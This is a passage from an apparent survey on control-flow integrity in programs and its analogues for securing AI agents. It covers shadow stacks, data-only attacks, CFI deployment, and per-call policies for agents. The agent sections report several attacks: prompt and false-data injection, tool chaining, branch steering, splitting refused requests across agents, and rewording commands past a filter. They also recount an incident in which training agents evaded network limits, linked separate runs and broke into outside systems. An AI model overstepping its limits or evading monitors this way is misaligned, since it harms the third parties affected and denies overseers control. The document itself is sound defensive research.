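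A shadow stack makes the policy stateful, as the stored bit did in the four-tool example. That example needed only one bit, but a shadow stack needs an entry for every call in progress, so its memory grows and shrinks during the run. The benefit multiplies with each return an attacker controls. If 100 places call each function and an attacker controls three returns in a row, a fixed policy permits 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 combinations of destinations, while a strict shadow stack permits one.

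Without a shadow stack, an attacker can create loops. If a program calls the same function twice in succession, the attacker can make the second call return to the point after the first, so the program repeats code meant to run once. Each transfer in the loop also occurs in benign runs.

Carlini and colleagues tested the ideal policy on six programs with published flaws. Since nobody can run the policy, they checked by hand that every indirect transfer in their attacks also occurs in normal use. They first checked whether each published flaw would still give an attacker control of the program's memory. They then assumed the attacker had such control at one moment of the run and looked for ways to execute arbitrary code, meaning that the attacker can use all the program's permissions. The last two columns of the table give the results under that assumption, and "no" means they found no way.

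| Program | Published flaw gives control of memory | Arbitrary code, no shadow stack | Arbitrary code, with shadow stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nginx | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apache | No | Yes | Yes |
| smbclient (file sharing) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wireshark (network analysis) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xpdf (document reader) | Not tested | Yes | No |
| MySQL client (database) | Not tested | Yes | No |

The shadow stack reduced the number of programs in which an attacker could execute arbitrary code from six to three. In Nginx, for example, only the main process starts other programs, and no legitimate path leads to that code from the worker processes, which handle outside requests. Misdirected returns created such a path, and the shadow stack removed it. An attacker could still read any file the server could access, and information leaks remained possible in all six programs.

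Carlini and colleagues report powerful attacks in five of the six cases, all except Apache. Two of these results are less certain, because they could not reproduce the published attacks on xpdf and the MySQL client and had to assume that those flaws give control of memory. Evans and colleagues credit the same study with remote code execution in only one program. They may have left out Apache, whose published flaw no longer worked, and Wireshark, where the attacker could write to any of the user's files, which Carlini and colleagues treat as equivalent to executing code.

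For smbclient, even the ideal policy with a shadow stack gave almost no protection. The program sends its user's commands to a file server, so its legitimate paths already include everything the user can do on that server. An attacker who controls the program's memory can issue any of those commands.

A shadow stack also protects only returns. In the sorting program, an attacker can still swap "less than" for "greater than", because the routine legitimately calls both. To prevent this, the policy would have to permit only the comparison function that belongs to whichever of the two original calls is in progress.

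### Attacks that change only data

A data-only attack corrupts a program's data while every control transfer stays within the permitted paths. *Data-Only Attacks Are Easier than You Think* (Johannesmeyer, Bos and colleagues, 2024) describes a classic example from 2005. A web server keeps in memory the name of the folder containing the programs it may run for visitors. If an attacker overwrites that name, the server runs a program from a different folder. The server executes the same functions as it would for an ordinary visitor, and only an argument in its request to the operating system differs.

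Carlini and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for attacks in which the entire sequence of instructions could also occur in a benign run. No policy based on transfers alone can stop such an attack, even with a complete record of the run, because the attack and the benign run always fall into the same group. The point still holds for current defences. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) explains that data-only attacks do not violate CFI because they corrupt no code pointers (stored addresses of code).

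An attacker who controls the arguments of a single permitted call can sometimes make it carry out any computation. Carlini and colleagues showed this for a standard C function that formats text, and a shadow stack does not prevent it. Only a few functions have this weakness, though, and Hu, Shinde and colleagues (2016) point out in *Data-Oriented Programming* that versions of this function on Linux and Windows can restrict the feature responsible.

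Hu and colleagues wanted to know whether data-only attacks could be as powerful in ordinary code. Most researchers believed such attacks could do only limited things, such as change a setting or leak a secret. In data-oriented programming, the gadgets are operations the program performs anyway, such as adding two numbers or copying a value. A loop in the program runs them repeatedly, and the attacker's data determines what they work on each time. Return-oriented programming also chains gadgets, but it needs false return addresses.

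The researchers examined nine programs and found 7,518 such gadgets. Eight of the programs contained every kind of gadget that arbitrary computation requires. A particular flaw may not give access to them, however, so the researchers took one published flaw per program and traced which gadgets an attacker could reach through it. In four programs, the flaw gave access to at least one gadget of each kind and a loop to run them. The researchers checked a sample of the gadgets by hand and confirmed that at least two programs, Wireshark and the file server ProFTPD, were Turing-complete.

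Hu and colleagues also built three complete attacks. The first got around the random placement of code in memory without leaking any addresses over the network. The second turned a server into a bot that takes commands from the attacker, using more than 700 interactions with the server. None of the three changed a return address or any other code pointer, so a shadow stack would not have detected them.

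The third attack defeated one implementation of CFI by changing the permissions of read-only memory. That implementation relied on information stored in the memory of the program it protected, so an attack on data could disable the check on control transfers. This violates the requirement that an untrusted program must not be able to alter its monitor.

The boundary between data and control is not always clear. Evans and colleagues found that large C programs often store a function's address next to its arguments in an ordinary data structure, where one memory flaw can change both. *Await() a Second* (2025) reports that C++ coroutines, a newer language feature that lets functions pause and resume, keep critical execution data in writable memory and so undermine both coarse and fine CFI.

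### Fewer attacks, and harder ones

Defenders can reply that a policy can be worthwhile without stopping every attack, and Carlini and colleagues largely agree. They conclude that CFI with a shadow stack makes some flaws unexploitable, limits the attacker to the system calls (requests to the operating system) available to the program, and forces the attacker to tailor the attack to that program. The Apache flaw in their study was dangerous on some systems because it gave an attacker influence over a function pointer. Under CFI, the attacker could not redirect that pointer anywhere useful.

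Data-only attacks seemed to support this reply, because for years they took a lot of expert work. *Practical Data-Only Attack Generation* (Johannesmeyer, Slowinska and colleagues, 2024) reviewed five earlier tools for building such attacks. Some worked only for a specific flaw, and others needed a person to find the starting point or connect the gadgets. Several aimed at Turing-completeness, which real attackers rarely need.

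Johannesmeyer and colleagues built a simpler tool, Einstein, which looks for data that an attacker could overwrite and that the server later passes unchanged to a sensitive system call. They assumed the server already had CFI and a shadow stack. In tests on five popular servers, Einstein found thousands of sensitive system calls that an attacker could influence. In four of the servers, between 82% and 98% of these calls received the attacker's data unchanged, compared with 27% in the fifth, the database PostgreSQL.

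For Nginx, the tool generated 944 working attacks and confirmed them automatically. One let the attacker run any program. Another 17 wrote data of the attacker's choice to a file of the attacker's choice, and 41 did the same for data sent over a network. The remaining 885 gave control over either the content or the destination, but not both. Carlini and colleagues had believed that an attacker could not run arbitrary programs from an Nginx worker process with a shadow stack. Their judgement may hold only for that setting.

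Einstein assumes an attacker who can already write anywhere in the server's memory and knows the relevant addresses. Its results therefore show that the later stage of an attack can be easy, but they don't measure how hard it is to reach that stage. On the other hand, the tool probably missed many opportunities for attack, because the test requests exercised only 27% to 49% of each server's code.

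The defenders' reply thus holds for the attacks CFI was designed to stop. Johannesmeyer and colleagues themselves write that diverting a program from its intended code is now very difficult and often infeasible. The reply is much weaker for data-only attacks, which they consider "well within reach of low-effort attackers".

Expert labour is also becoming less of an obstacle to attackers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's model as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* reports that a year earlier the best models could find flaws but not reliably exploit them, and that they can now do both. A defence that works mainly by making each attack laborious loses value as models can do more of that work.

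Unchecked data is also the hardest of the three causes to remedy. Control-flow attacks typically overwrite a code pointer and misuse an indirect transfer, so a defence can cover most of them by checking only those transfers. A data-only attack may overwrite any data and affect any operation. Johannesmeyer and colleagues conclude that defences against data-only attacks can generally be comprehensive or practical, but not both. Comprehensive defences slow programs down or require major changes to software or hardware. The practical ones protect selected data or filter system calls, and many of the attacks on Nginx bypassed them.

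## What finer control-flow checks cost and which were adopted

Control-flow integrity (CFI) makes it much harder to hijack a program's jumps, but only in programs whose developers turn it on. Precise checks can slow a program down, break it, or take a lot of engineering work, and these drawbacks largely determined which versions of CFI reached ordinary phones and computers.

### Running time

In 2005 Abadi and colleagues described CFI as efficient and compatible with existing software, but in 2013 Zhang and colleagues wrote that performance and compatibility problems were limiting its adoption. Burow and colleagues cite a review of memory defences that helps explain this. According to the review, defences that slow programs by more than 10% rarely become widely used, and practitioners want a slowdown of less than 5%.

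Burow and colleagues measured newer versions of CFI built into compilers, the tools that turn source code into machine code. They compared each version with the same compiler without CFI. Their survey also lists figures that developers reported for their own systems, marked "reported" below. Clang is a widely used C and C++ compiler, and virtual calls are C++ calls whose destination depends on the object.

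| Version | What it checks | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Original CFI (2005) | All indirect transfers, by label | 16% (reported) |
| Clang, early version | Virtual calls only | 1.1% |
| Windows Control Flow Guard | Indirect calls, with one target set for all | 2.3% |
| πCFI (research) | Indirect calls and returns, with target sets that grow during the run | 4.0% |
| Clang, later version | All indirect calls, by type | 4.4% |
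| πCFI, more precise setting | The same, with finer distinctions between returns | 5.8% |
| bin-CFI (research) | All indirect transfers, with two labels and no source code | 8.5% (reported) |
| Lockdown (research) | Calls by library and returns by shadow stack, with no source code | 20% (reported) |

When a compiler adds the checks, making them more precise adds fairly little slowdown. πCFI's more precise setting adds less than two percentage points. Checks added without source code slow programs more, because a compiler has better information about the program. Bin-CFI works without source code, and its reported slowdown is more than three times that of the compiler-based Control Flow Guard, though their policies are roughly equally precise. The comparison is rough, since the tests ran on different machines. Newer processors also predict jumps better, which accounts for some of the improvement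 since 2005.

Each indirect transfer a program makes adds checking time, so the slowdown for a given program can be far from the average. The more precise πCFI setting had almost no effect on the speed of a program that searches protein sequences, but it slowed an XML converter by 17.6%. Lockdown slowed a Perl interpreter by 150%.

Some of the overhead figures are also low partly because the version leaves out some checks. Neither Clang's CFI nor Control Flow Guard checks returns. In *Shining Light on Shadow Stacks*, Burow, Zhang and Payer (2019) recommend adding a shadow stack to such defences to protect returns, but software shadow stacks add another 3% to 14% overhead on average. Experimental hardware designs protected both calls and returns with about 2% overhead.

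### Broken software

Speed benchmarks contain few of the features that cause trouble for CFI. Xu, Ghaffarinia and colleagues (2019) therefore wrote the 24 small test programs in *ConFIRM*, drawing on many hundreds of hours of debugging CFI-protected software. Most of the programs isolate one feature common in commercial products. One is the callback, where a program gives the operating system the address of a function to run when an event such as a mouse click occurs. The call then comes from code that the CFI tool did not prepare. Other tests cover exceptions, which can skip several returns at once, and programs that write new machine code while running, as browsers do for JavaScript.

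Xu and colleagues tested 12 CFI implementations and report that about 47% of the combinations of implementation and test were incompatible or insecure. By the counts in their summary, 39 of 219 combinations were incompatible, meaning the test program broke, and another 61 were insecure, meaning the program ran normally but the attack also worked. The table gives the results for eight of the implementations.

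| Implementation | Test program worked | Test program worked and attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Clang on Linux | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Windows Control Flow Guard | 22 of 22 | 13 of 22 |
| GCC's check on virtual calls | 18 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| πCFI | 14 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| OFI (no source code) | 20 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Reins (no source code) | 12 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| PathArmor (no source code) | 16 of 19 | 6 of 19 |
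| Lockdown (no source code) | 14 of 19 | 11 of 19 |

The checks built into mainstream compilers broke nothing because they left hard cases unchecked. For example, some functions read their own return addresses, which is partly why Clang, GCC and Microsoft left returns unprotected. All the research systems broke something, yet only OFI stopped attacks in a larger share of tests than Clang on Linux did. On the callback test, πCFI falsely reported a violation and ended a harmless program.

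The tests also revealed slowdowns that speed benchmarks miss. PathArmor inspects the last 16 jumps before each dangerous system call. Its developers reported an average slowdown of 3%, but Xu and colleagues measured 1,221% in a test that repeatedly loads a library while running.

The tests cover features known to cause problems and are weighted equally, so the pass rates don't predict how many real programs would fail. One attack is still worrying because it defeated every implementation. In that attack, one thread overwrote the return address of another thread running in parallel in the same program.

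### Engineering effort

Compiler-based CFI needs the source code, so usually only a program's own developers can add it. Clang's version also needs link-time optimisation, in which the compiler analyses the whole program at once instead of one file at a time. *Twenty years later* (Houy and Bartel, 2024) notes that this optimisation takes substantially more memory and processor time. It also cites overhead of up to 15% on Chromium, the open-source base of the Chrome browser, from a scheme that Clang's developers had not yet optimised for program size.

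Developers may also have to change the source code. Burow and colleagues patched seven benchmarks for πCFI and three for the later version of Clang's CFI, which otherwise reported violations in them. According to Houy and Bartel, Android's developers had to extend and patch Clang's CFI to keep it from crashing programs. A type-based check stops a program whenever a function's type differs from the type used in the call, even if the mismatch is harmless. Developers can exempt such functions, but then someone has to maintain the list of exemptions.

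Separately built libraries are harder to handle because a program's compiler has no list of the functions in someone else's library. *SoK* (Becker, Hollick and Classen, 2024), a survey of CFI in shipped products, describes Clang's solution. Each protected library contains a checking function. Before an indirect call into the library, the program passes this function the destination and the expected type, and the function accepts or rejects the call. An unprotected library has no checking function, so Clang allows calls to any address in it. Loading one such library therefore adds all its code to the allowed targets of every protected call that uses this mechanism.

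### Measuring what a policy still permits

Developers would find these costs easier to judge if they could measure what precision buys. Since average target reduction gives nearly every design a score above 99%, Burow and colleagues proposed a score based on the target sets themselves:

score = number of target sets / size of the largest set.

Suppose a program has 1,000 functions that indirect calls can reach. A policy that divides them into 100 sets of ten scores 100/10 = 10. A policy that gives 900 functions a set of their own and puts the remaining 100 in one set scores 901/100, or about 9. An attacker who takes over a call can send it to any of ten functions under the first policy, and to either one or 100 under the second, depending on the call. Which policy is safer therefore depends on which calls the attacker can control, and the score doesn't measure that.

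Burow and colleagues also found that finer analysis does not always shrink the largest set. IFCC, the forerunner of Clang's CFI, could put all functions in one set or separate them by their full types. On the Perl benchmark, separating them by full type still left some sets about as large as the single set. Some programs are hard to divide, because a few of their calls have unusually many destinations. This was true in six benchmarks even when the researchers counted only the destinations those calls used in test runs.

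Muntean, Neumayer and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Control Flow Integrity with LLVM-CFI*, counted target sets without averaging them. Their analysis tool, LLVM-CFI, which is separate from the CFI built into Clang, models published policies and counts the functions that each call could reach under them. The table shows five of the eight policies, applied to the virtual calls in Chrome 33, which has 232,593 functions.

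| What the policy goes by | Median set | 90% of calls have at most | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of arguments | 97,041 | 201,477 | 232,593 |
| Whether the function is a virtual method | 68,560 | 68,560 | 68,560 |
| Types of the arguments | 7,633 | 64,315 | 64,315 |
| Types of the arguments and the function's name | 3 | 48 | 3,029 |
| Class of the object | 2 | 15 | 4,486 |

Adding the function's name reduces the median set from 7,633 functions to three. Of the last two policies, the class-based one has the smaller median set size and the name-based one has the smaller maximum. Muntean and colleagues found no clear winner.

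The same policy can also be precise for one program and loose for another. When the policy is based on argument types and covers all indirect calls, the median set of allowed targets has two functions in the data store Memcached, 14 in the database Redis and 75 in the web server Nginx. Program size doesn't fully explain the differences, since Redis has more than twice as many functions as Nginx.

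Neither measure predicts whether an attack will work. That also depends on what the allowed functions do, since a set of two is dangerous if one of them can start another program. It depends too on whether an attacker can reach the call, and if none can, a set of thousands may be harmless. Muntean and colleagues accept that no existing measure determines how secure a protected program is. Burow and colleagues would prefer to have people attack each program, but note that the results would depend on the analysts and programs chosen. LLVM-CFI also models idealised policies, so its counts leave out gaps such as unprotected libraries.

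### What products check

Becker and colleagues found some form of CFI on all the most common operating systems in 2024. Most versions in use treated calls coarsely.

Microsoft introduced Control Flow Guard in 2014. When a program loads, Windows builds a map of the functions that indirect calls may reach. Each protected call checks its target against this map, so all protected calls have the same set of allowed targets. Microsoft was also developing a finer successor, eXtended Flow Guard (XFG), which in 2024 was available only in preview versions of Windows. XFG stores a number derived largely from a function's type just before the function, and the caller checks that number. Because the number is stored next to the function, calls between separately built libraries need no extra machinery.

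The finer policy, XFG, also reopened a gap that the coarser Control Flow Guard had closed. Control Flow Guard lets developers mark functions that no indirect call should reach. Becker and colleagues found that XFG gave these functions type numbers anyway, so any indirect call with a matching type could reach them. They reported the problem to Microsoft.

Intel processors from the 11th generation on combine a coarse check on calls with a precise one on returns. Branch tracking requires every indirect call or jump to land on a special marker instruction, but accepts any marker. For returns, the processor keeps a shadow stack in memory that ordinary instructions cannot write to.

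A hardware shadow stack also solves a timing problem. On Intel-compatible processors, a call first writes the return address to ordinary memory, and software can copy it to a shadow stack only afterwards, so another thread can change the address in between. Microsoft found this flaw, along with information leaks, when it tested a software shadow stack. Houy and Bartel report that Clang removed its software version for these processors because of the timing problem. With Intel's hardware shadow stack, the call instruction writes both copies itself.

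ARM processors, which most phones use, can protect returns without a second stack. The processor computes a short cryptographic code from the return address, the current position on the stack and a secret key, and stores it in unused bits of the address. It verifies the code before returning. This is less precise than a second stack, because an attacker can substitute another return address that was signed at the same stack position. ARM's hardware check on calls is coarse, with three kinds of marker that distinguish calls from jumps.

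### How much software has the checks

In a preview version of Windows 11, Becker and colleagues found that 86% of program files and libraries had XFG, 12% had only Control Flow Guard and under 3% had neither. On average, about 4% of the listed functions in XFG files still had only the older Control Flow Guard marking, so any indirect call in the file could reach them. Windows for ARM signed return addresses in 92% of files.

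Android had much less protection, even though it has used Clang's CFI since version 8.1. The table gives the percentage of files with each check in some of the 33 Android images that Becker and colleagues examined. The generic images contain Android without a manufacturer's additions.

| Android image | Programs with call checks | Libraries with call checks | Programs with signed returns | Libraries with signed returns |
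|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, Android 10 | 4.9 | 9.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Generic, Android 12 | 9.0 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 5.6 |
| Generic, Android 14 | 9.3 | 8.0 | 39.3 | 22.2 |
| Google Pixel 7 | 7.3 | 16.8 | 12.8 | 9.5 |
| Samsung Galaxy S22 | 7.3 | 12.2 | 23.5 | 17.2 |
| Xiaomi 13 | 47.9 | 65.2 | 94.2 | 92.6 |

Even these figures overstate how well calls were protected, because every protected program depended on at least one unprotected library, and the standard C library was never protected. Becker and colleagues conclude that CFI has almost no security benefit until deployment is complete.

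Houy and Bartel's results look more encouraging. They found call checks in 28.7% of files in Google's Android 13, up from about 7% in Android 10, while Becker and colleagues describe coverage as stagnant. The two teams probably counted different sets of files. Becker and colleagues list kernel modules (add-ons to the core of the operating system) separately, and all 241 of them on the Pixel 7 had call checks. Adding these to the phone's programs and libraries raises coverage to 29%, almost exactly Houy and Bartel's figure. The generic images contain no kernel modules, so they would not show an increase that came from those modules. Counting kernel modules does not fully explain the difference in shadow stacks, which Houy and Bartel found in 31.6% of files. The combined Pixel 7 figure is only about 16%, nearly all of it in kernel modules.

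Coverage on Linux was lower still. Houy and Bartel found compiler checks on calls in 0.22% of files in Debian's 2022 release and 0.08% in Ubuntu's. Becker and colleagues reported that in September 2023, four major distributions built applications to support Intel's shadow stack, but none yet shipped a kernel that could enable it for those applications. Linux 6.6 added kernel support.

### The kinds of precision that spread

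The checks that became more common rely on information that is already available. Each call produces the one correct return address, so the hardware only has to preserve or sign it. Most existing programs can use Intel's shadow stack without recompilation. In the generic Android images, the share of programs with signed returns rose from zero in Android 11 to 39% in Android 14, while the share with call checks barely changed.

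Function types are also readily available because the compiler needs them anyway. Checking them takes little running time, and XFG's coverage suggests that one company can apply the checks widely to code it builds itself. Wide use is difficult on Android because many suppliers must rebuild their libraries and fix mismatched types. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, had almost the same coverage as Google's own software on the Pixel 7. Houy and Bartel suggest that GrapheneOS's developers either did not prioritize call checks or found them too difficult to deploy more widely.

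Checks that depend on analysing the whole program have mostly stayed in research. Burow and colleagues recommended that all future CFI analyse the order of a program's steps and the context of each call. Most of the deployed call checks that Becker and colleagues describe rely on a marker, a list of permitted functions or a type. They also found no deployed version that rewrites finished programs, and in the two cases where products had adopted research designs, the researchers had direct ties to industry.

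## Where the comparison between programs and agents holds

Control-flow integrity (CFI) spread where the information it needed was already available, such as the return address that every call produces. A monitor for an agent works with different information, so experience with CFI is useful only to the extent that agents resemble programs. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) draws this comparison by likening chains of harmless tools to return-oriented programming, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) does so by adapting the definition of CFI to agents.

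### The terms side by side

| In a program | In an agent | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Gadget | Allowed tool call | Legitimate alone, harmful in some sequences |
| Target set | Tools and arguments allowed at one step | Limits what can happen next |
| Control-flow graph | Task plan | Sets out the permitted sequences |
| Corrupted data | Attacker-written text | Outside input that changes which steps run, or what they work on |

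Tool calls closely resemble gadgets. Shah and Kathrotia built a test set in which the same 32 developer tools serve both ordinary tasks and attacks. For example, one tool posts test results in an ordinary task and leaks database passwords in an attack. Five scanners that examined each tool separately flagged none of them. This was expected because the researchers had chosen tools with nothing wrong in them. But it means that no list of good and bad tools could separate the attacks from ordinary work. An unprotected agent completed 223 of the 280 main attacks.

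Peters-Gill and colleagues define an agent's task plan, or control-flow plan, as a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools the agent calls and in what order, given the results that come back. An agent has control-flow integrity (CFI) if it stays within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. CaMeL, a 2025 design, achieves this with two models. One writes the plan and never reads outside material, while the other reads outside material but can't call tools. An email can then affect which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it can't add a branch.

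If an agent treats attacker-written text as an instruction, it abandons the user's task for the attacker's, much as a hijacked jump diverts a program. If it takes the text as fact, it continues the user's task using false information, which resembles a data-only attack. Choi, Kim and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on an agent using GPT-5.2 in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026). Injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, with or without added defences, but false data succeeded up to 50% of the time. Only a strict version of CaMeL that tracks the origin of data stopped all the false-data attacks, and it reduced the agent's utility to 36.5%, from 86.5% with no defence. Developers of ordinary programs face a similar choice between comprehensive and practical defences against data-only attacks.

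An attacker can also use a false cue on the screen, such as a fake button, to lead the agent down a dangerous branch that its plan already contains. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) ran 74 such attacks. The attacks succeeded 67 times against an agent without a fixed plan and 65 times against one that followed a plan. The researchers designed them to work inside a plan, so the result doesn't count against plans in general. It does match Carlini and colleagues' finding that even the ideal graph left harmful paths open in programs.

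The comparison is weakest at the line between data and instructions, because text that one agent treats as data can reach another agent as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and planted an instruction in a database. The first two agents treated it as data and kept to their plans, but the second included it in a request to the third, which took it as part of what its user wanted and sent private data to an outsider. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never when the agents also separated instructions from untrusted data in their messages to each other.

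### A purpose that comes with each request

An analyst can work out a program's intended paths, at least roughly, from its source code. A general-purpose agent has no such code. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) write in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that the model "represents all possible programs at once". In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 7745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The right policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box, but nobody can know this before the request arrives. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change when the agent's record already contains text from strangers.

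Designers have tried several substitutes for source code. *AgentArmor* (2025) builds a graph from the record of the agent's run. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) permits only actions consistent with known legitimate runs. In *SPA* (2026), a model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and an interpreter carries it out without adding, removing or reordering steps. All three have gaps that source code would not have. A record of a run doesn't show what the agent should have done, known runs can't cover every harmless new request, and a model can write a bad plan.

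*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the 2026 position paper, shares some authors with the earlier report and says more about the problem of turning a request into a policy. A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on what counts as sensitive, but this varies with context and formal policy languages cannot express it. Ideally, the request and the formal policy would agree on every decision, but ordinary language is too ambiguous for anyone to check this with certainty. Existing systems can reliably enforce a given policy, but the translation is a weak point because they typically leave it to a model without checking the result.

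Missing source code makes fine-grained policies harder to write, but a policy for one request can be much narrower than a control-flow graph for a whole program. Even the ideal control-flow integrity (CFI) policy barely protected the file-sharing program smbclient, because its legitimate paths include every command its user could give. A task-specific policy has to permit only the commands that the current request needs.

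Agents also have good reasons to accept new instructions during a run. They learn to use a tool from its documentation, or find that one issue depends on another and decide to summarise both. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to programs that load new code while running. Browsers do this constantly, and restrict each script according to the site it came from. It is hard to establish where an agent's instructions came from, and there is no dependable sandbox for instructions it has just read.

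*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that agents have no equivalent of CFI for deciding which new instructions to follow. CaMeL achieves CFI by accepting no new instructions at all, which rules out tasks whose next steps depend on them. David C's article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives a blunter rule, that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. This rule requires no judgement about individual instructions, but it would stop an agent reading a stranger's issue from commenting on it in the user's name.

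### Tools that do too much or too little

A gadget is usually a few instructions long, while a shell tool, which runs text commands, can do almost anything the computer can. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, six recent models averaged 34 to 57 tool calls per session and made 30% to 51% of them through the shell. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) studied agents doing office work and found that when the shell was the only tool, more than 94% of calls combined several operations. A single call can therefore contain a whole harmful combination, and a policy based on tool names, or even on the order of calls, cannot separate the steps within it.

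An operator can replace the shell with a catalogue of narrow tools. Mak and colleagues measured how this affects agents' performance on two benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company, and APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and law. The table gives average scores in percent, with credit for partly finished tasks.

| What the agent may use | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
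|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue, one call at a time | 44.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Programs built only from catalogue tools | 52.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 | 37.8 |
| Shell only | 69.4 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 44.6 |

The loss is over 20 points on TheAgentCompany and between 5 and 7 on APEX-Agents. Part of the larger loss may come from the tool catalogue. TheAgentCompany has no tools of this kind, so the researchers wrote 60, whereas APEX-Agents came with its own.

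The other option is to keep the shell and check what each command would do. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats shell commands, database queries and changes to code as data that carries effects. The monitor must approve the exact effect, each important argument, and the decision to make the call. In 400 test episodes with a coding agent, no unauthorised action got through, and the agent safely completed 231 tasks.

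Agents that operate a screen have the opposite problem, because a click carries too little information about its effect. The same click may open a harmless tab or confirm an irreversible transfer, as Zingrillo and colleagues note. The two systems-security papers call this a semantic gap. In older systems, each layer enforces the rules it has the information for. The operating system controls access to files, and the browser controls which cookies a site receives. An agent goes straight from a broad request to a click, with no layer in between where a rule about payments would make sense. Zingrillo and colleagues' defence checks the web request that a click triggers, rather than the click itself. It stopped every attack in their benchmark and kept 97% of the agent's utility on tasks without an attack.

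Fine-grained policies are harder for agents than for programs when the agent runs shell commands or clicks on a screen. They are easier when the agent uses narrow tools, because "send email" and a recipient's address reveal far more about what will happen than the destination of a jump in a program does.

### Refusals, retries and overreach

A hijacked program does whatever the attacker chose, but a model may refuse. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash refused 15.4% of direct high-risk requests. Refusals fell to zero when one agent split the request into harmless-looking parts and handed them to another. Across three successive versions of Gemini Flash, the attack success rate rose from 72.9% to 79.4% and then 84.5%, because the newer, more capable models were better at completing long sequences. Refusals slightly reduce what the policy must block, but on these figures they are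 too rare to justify a coarser policy.

The consequences of blocking a step matter more. CFI normally ends the program, so a false alarm crashes it. An agent can look for another way to finish the task, which makes false alarms less disruptive and stricter policies easier to tolerate. With Shah and Kathrotia's own defence on, an agent solved 98 of 100 harmless tasks, up from 91 without it, partly because the blocks cut short some aimless runs that would have timed out.

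Retrying also helps an agent get past a loose rule. For one type of attack, Shah and Kathrotia tried a filter that looked only at the text of commands. The agent reworded blocked commands, and attacks succeeded in 19 of 30 tasks, compared with 17 without the filter. The difference could be chance, but the filter gave no protection.

Overreach has no counterpart in CFI, which takes the program's own code as the standard of legitimate behaviour. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident that occurred while OpenAI was training and testing agents internally with some safeguards switched off. The agents used a shared service for downloading software to communicate between runs that were supposed to be separate and to get around limits on internet access. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research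 cluster. No outside attacker directed them. The paper attributes the incident to incomplete enforcement, because the restrictions did not cover outside requests that the download service could make on the agents' behalf.

Fine-grained policies are harder to write when an agent may take unauthorised actions without being influenced by untrusted text. A monitor that checks for that influence will miss these actions, and a plan written by the agent may already include them. The policy therefore has to specify what the user authorised.

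### Time for slow checks

There is clearly more time to check each action by an agent than each step of a program. Designers of CFI compete to reduce slowdowns by single percentage points. *FineIBT* (2023), a fine-grained form of CFI, reduced a server program's throughput by 1.17% in one test. Agents act far less often than programs do. Mak and colleagues' agents made a median of roughly 8 to 14 tool calls per task, depending on the tools and the benchmark. Shah and Kathrotia's checks added about 61 millionths of a second per call, while the model took 1.5 to 3.5 seconds for each turn.

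Much slower checks would still be practical. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents in use, found that a tool call took 16.8 seconds on average. At that rate, 50 calls take 14 minutes, and a one-second check on each would add 50 seconds. But a few slow calls raise the average considerably. About 70% of Claude's calls took less than a second, so a one-second check would more than double the time each of those takes.

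Extra time does not solve the problem of tracking where data came from, because a monitor would still have to know which inputs influenced which outputs. A model mixes everything it reads, so at present the monitor can only assume that every input influenced the output and give the output all of the inputs' labels. Both systems-security papers warn of the resulting "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

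Allowing slow checks also makes it practical to use a second model as the monitor, but both papers object to relying on one. Christodorescu and colleagues compare such a monitor to a processor that usually, but not always, refuses to run injected code. If the monitor stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker with 100 tries has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. A CFI check also has gaps, but it always gives the same answer for the same input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts models as planners and advisers if a separate mechanism with explicit rules authorises each protected action.

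## Rules on single tool calls

The simplest explicit rules for agents are per-call policies, which evaluate each tool call by itself. Even these differ widely in how finely they distinguish between calls. Suppose a user asks an assistant to chart some sales figures and email the chart to a colleague, Ana.

| What the rule goes by | Example of a rule | Two calls it treats alike |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | The agent may use "send email" | An email to Ana and an email to a stranger |
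| Account scope | The agent may send mail from this account but not delete any | An email to Ana and an email to a stranger |
| Arguments | The agent may send email only to Ana's address | An email about sales and an email that lists salaries |
| Command text | The agent may run any command that starts with "python" | A script that draws the chart and a script that deletes files |

Surapani and colleagues would also limit how much of a tool's output reaches the model and how much authority an agent can pass to a helper agent. They point out that the field has no agreed way to evaluate such limits. They think a fair test would count wrongly refused calls and the burden on users as well as attacks stopped.

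### Tool lists and account scopes

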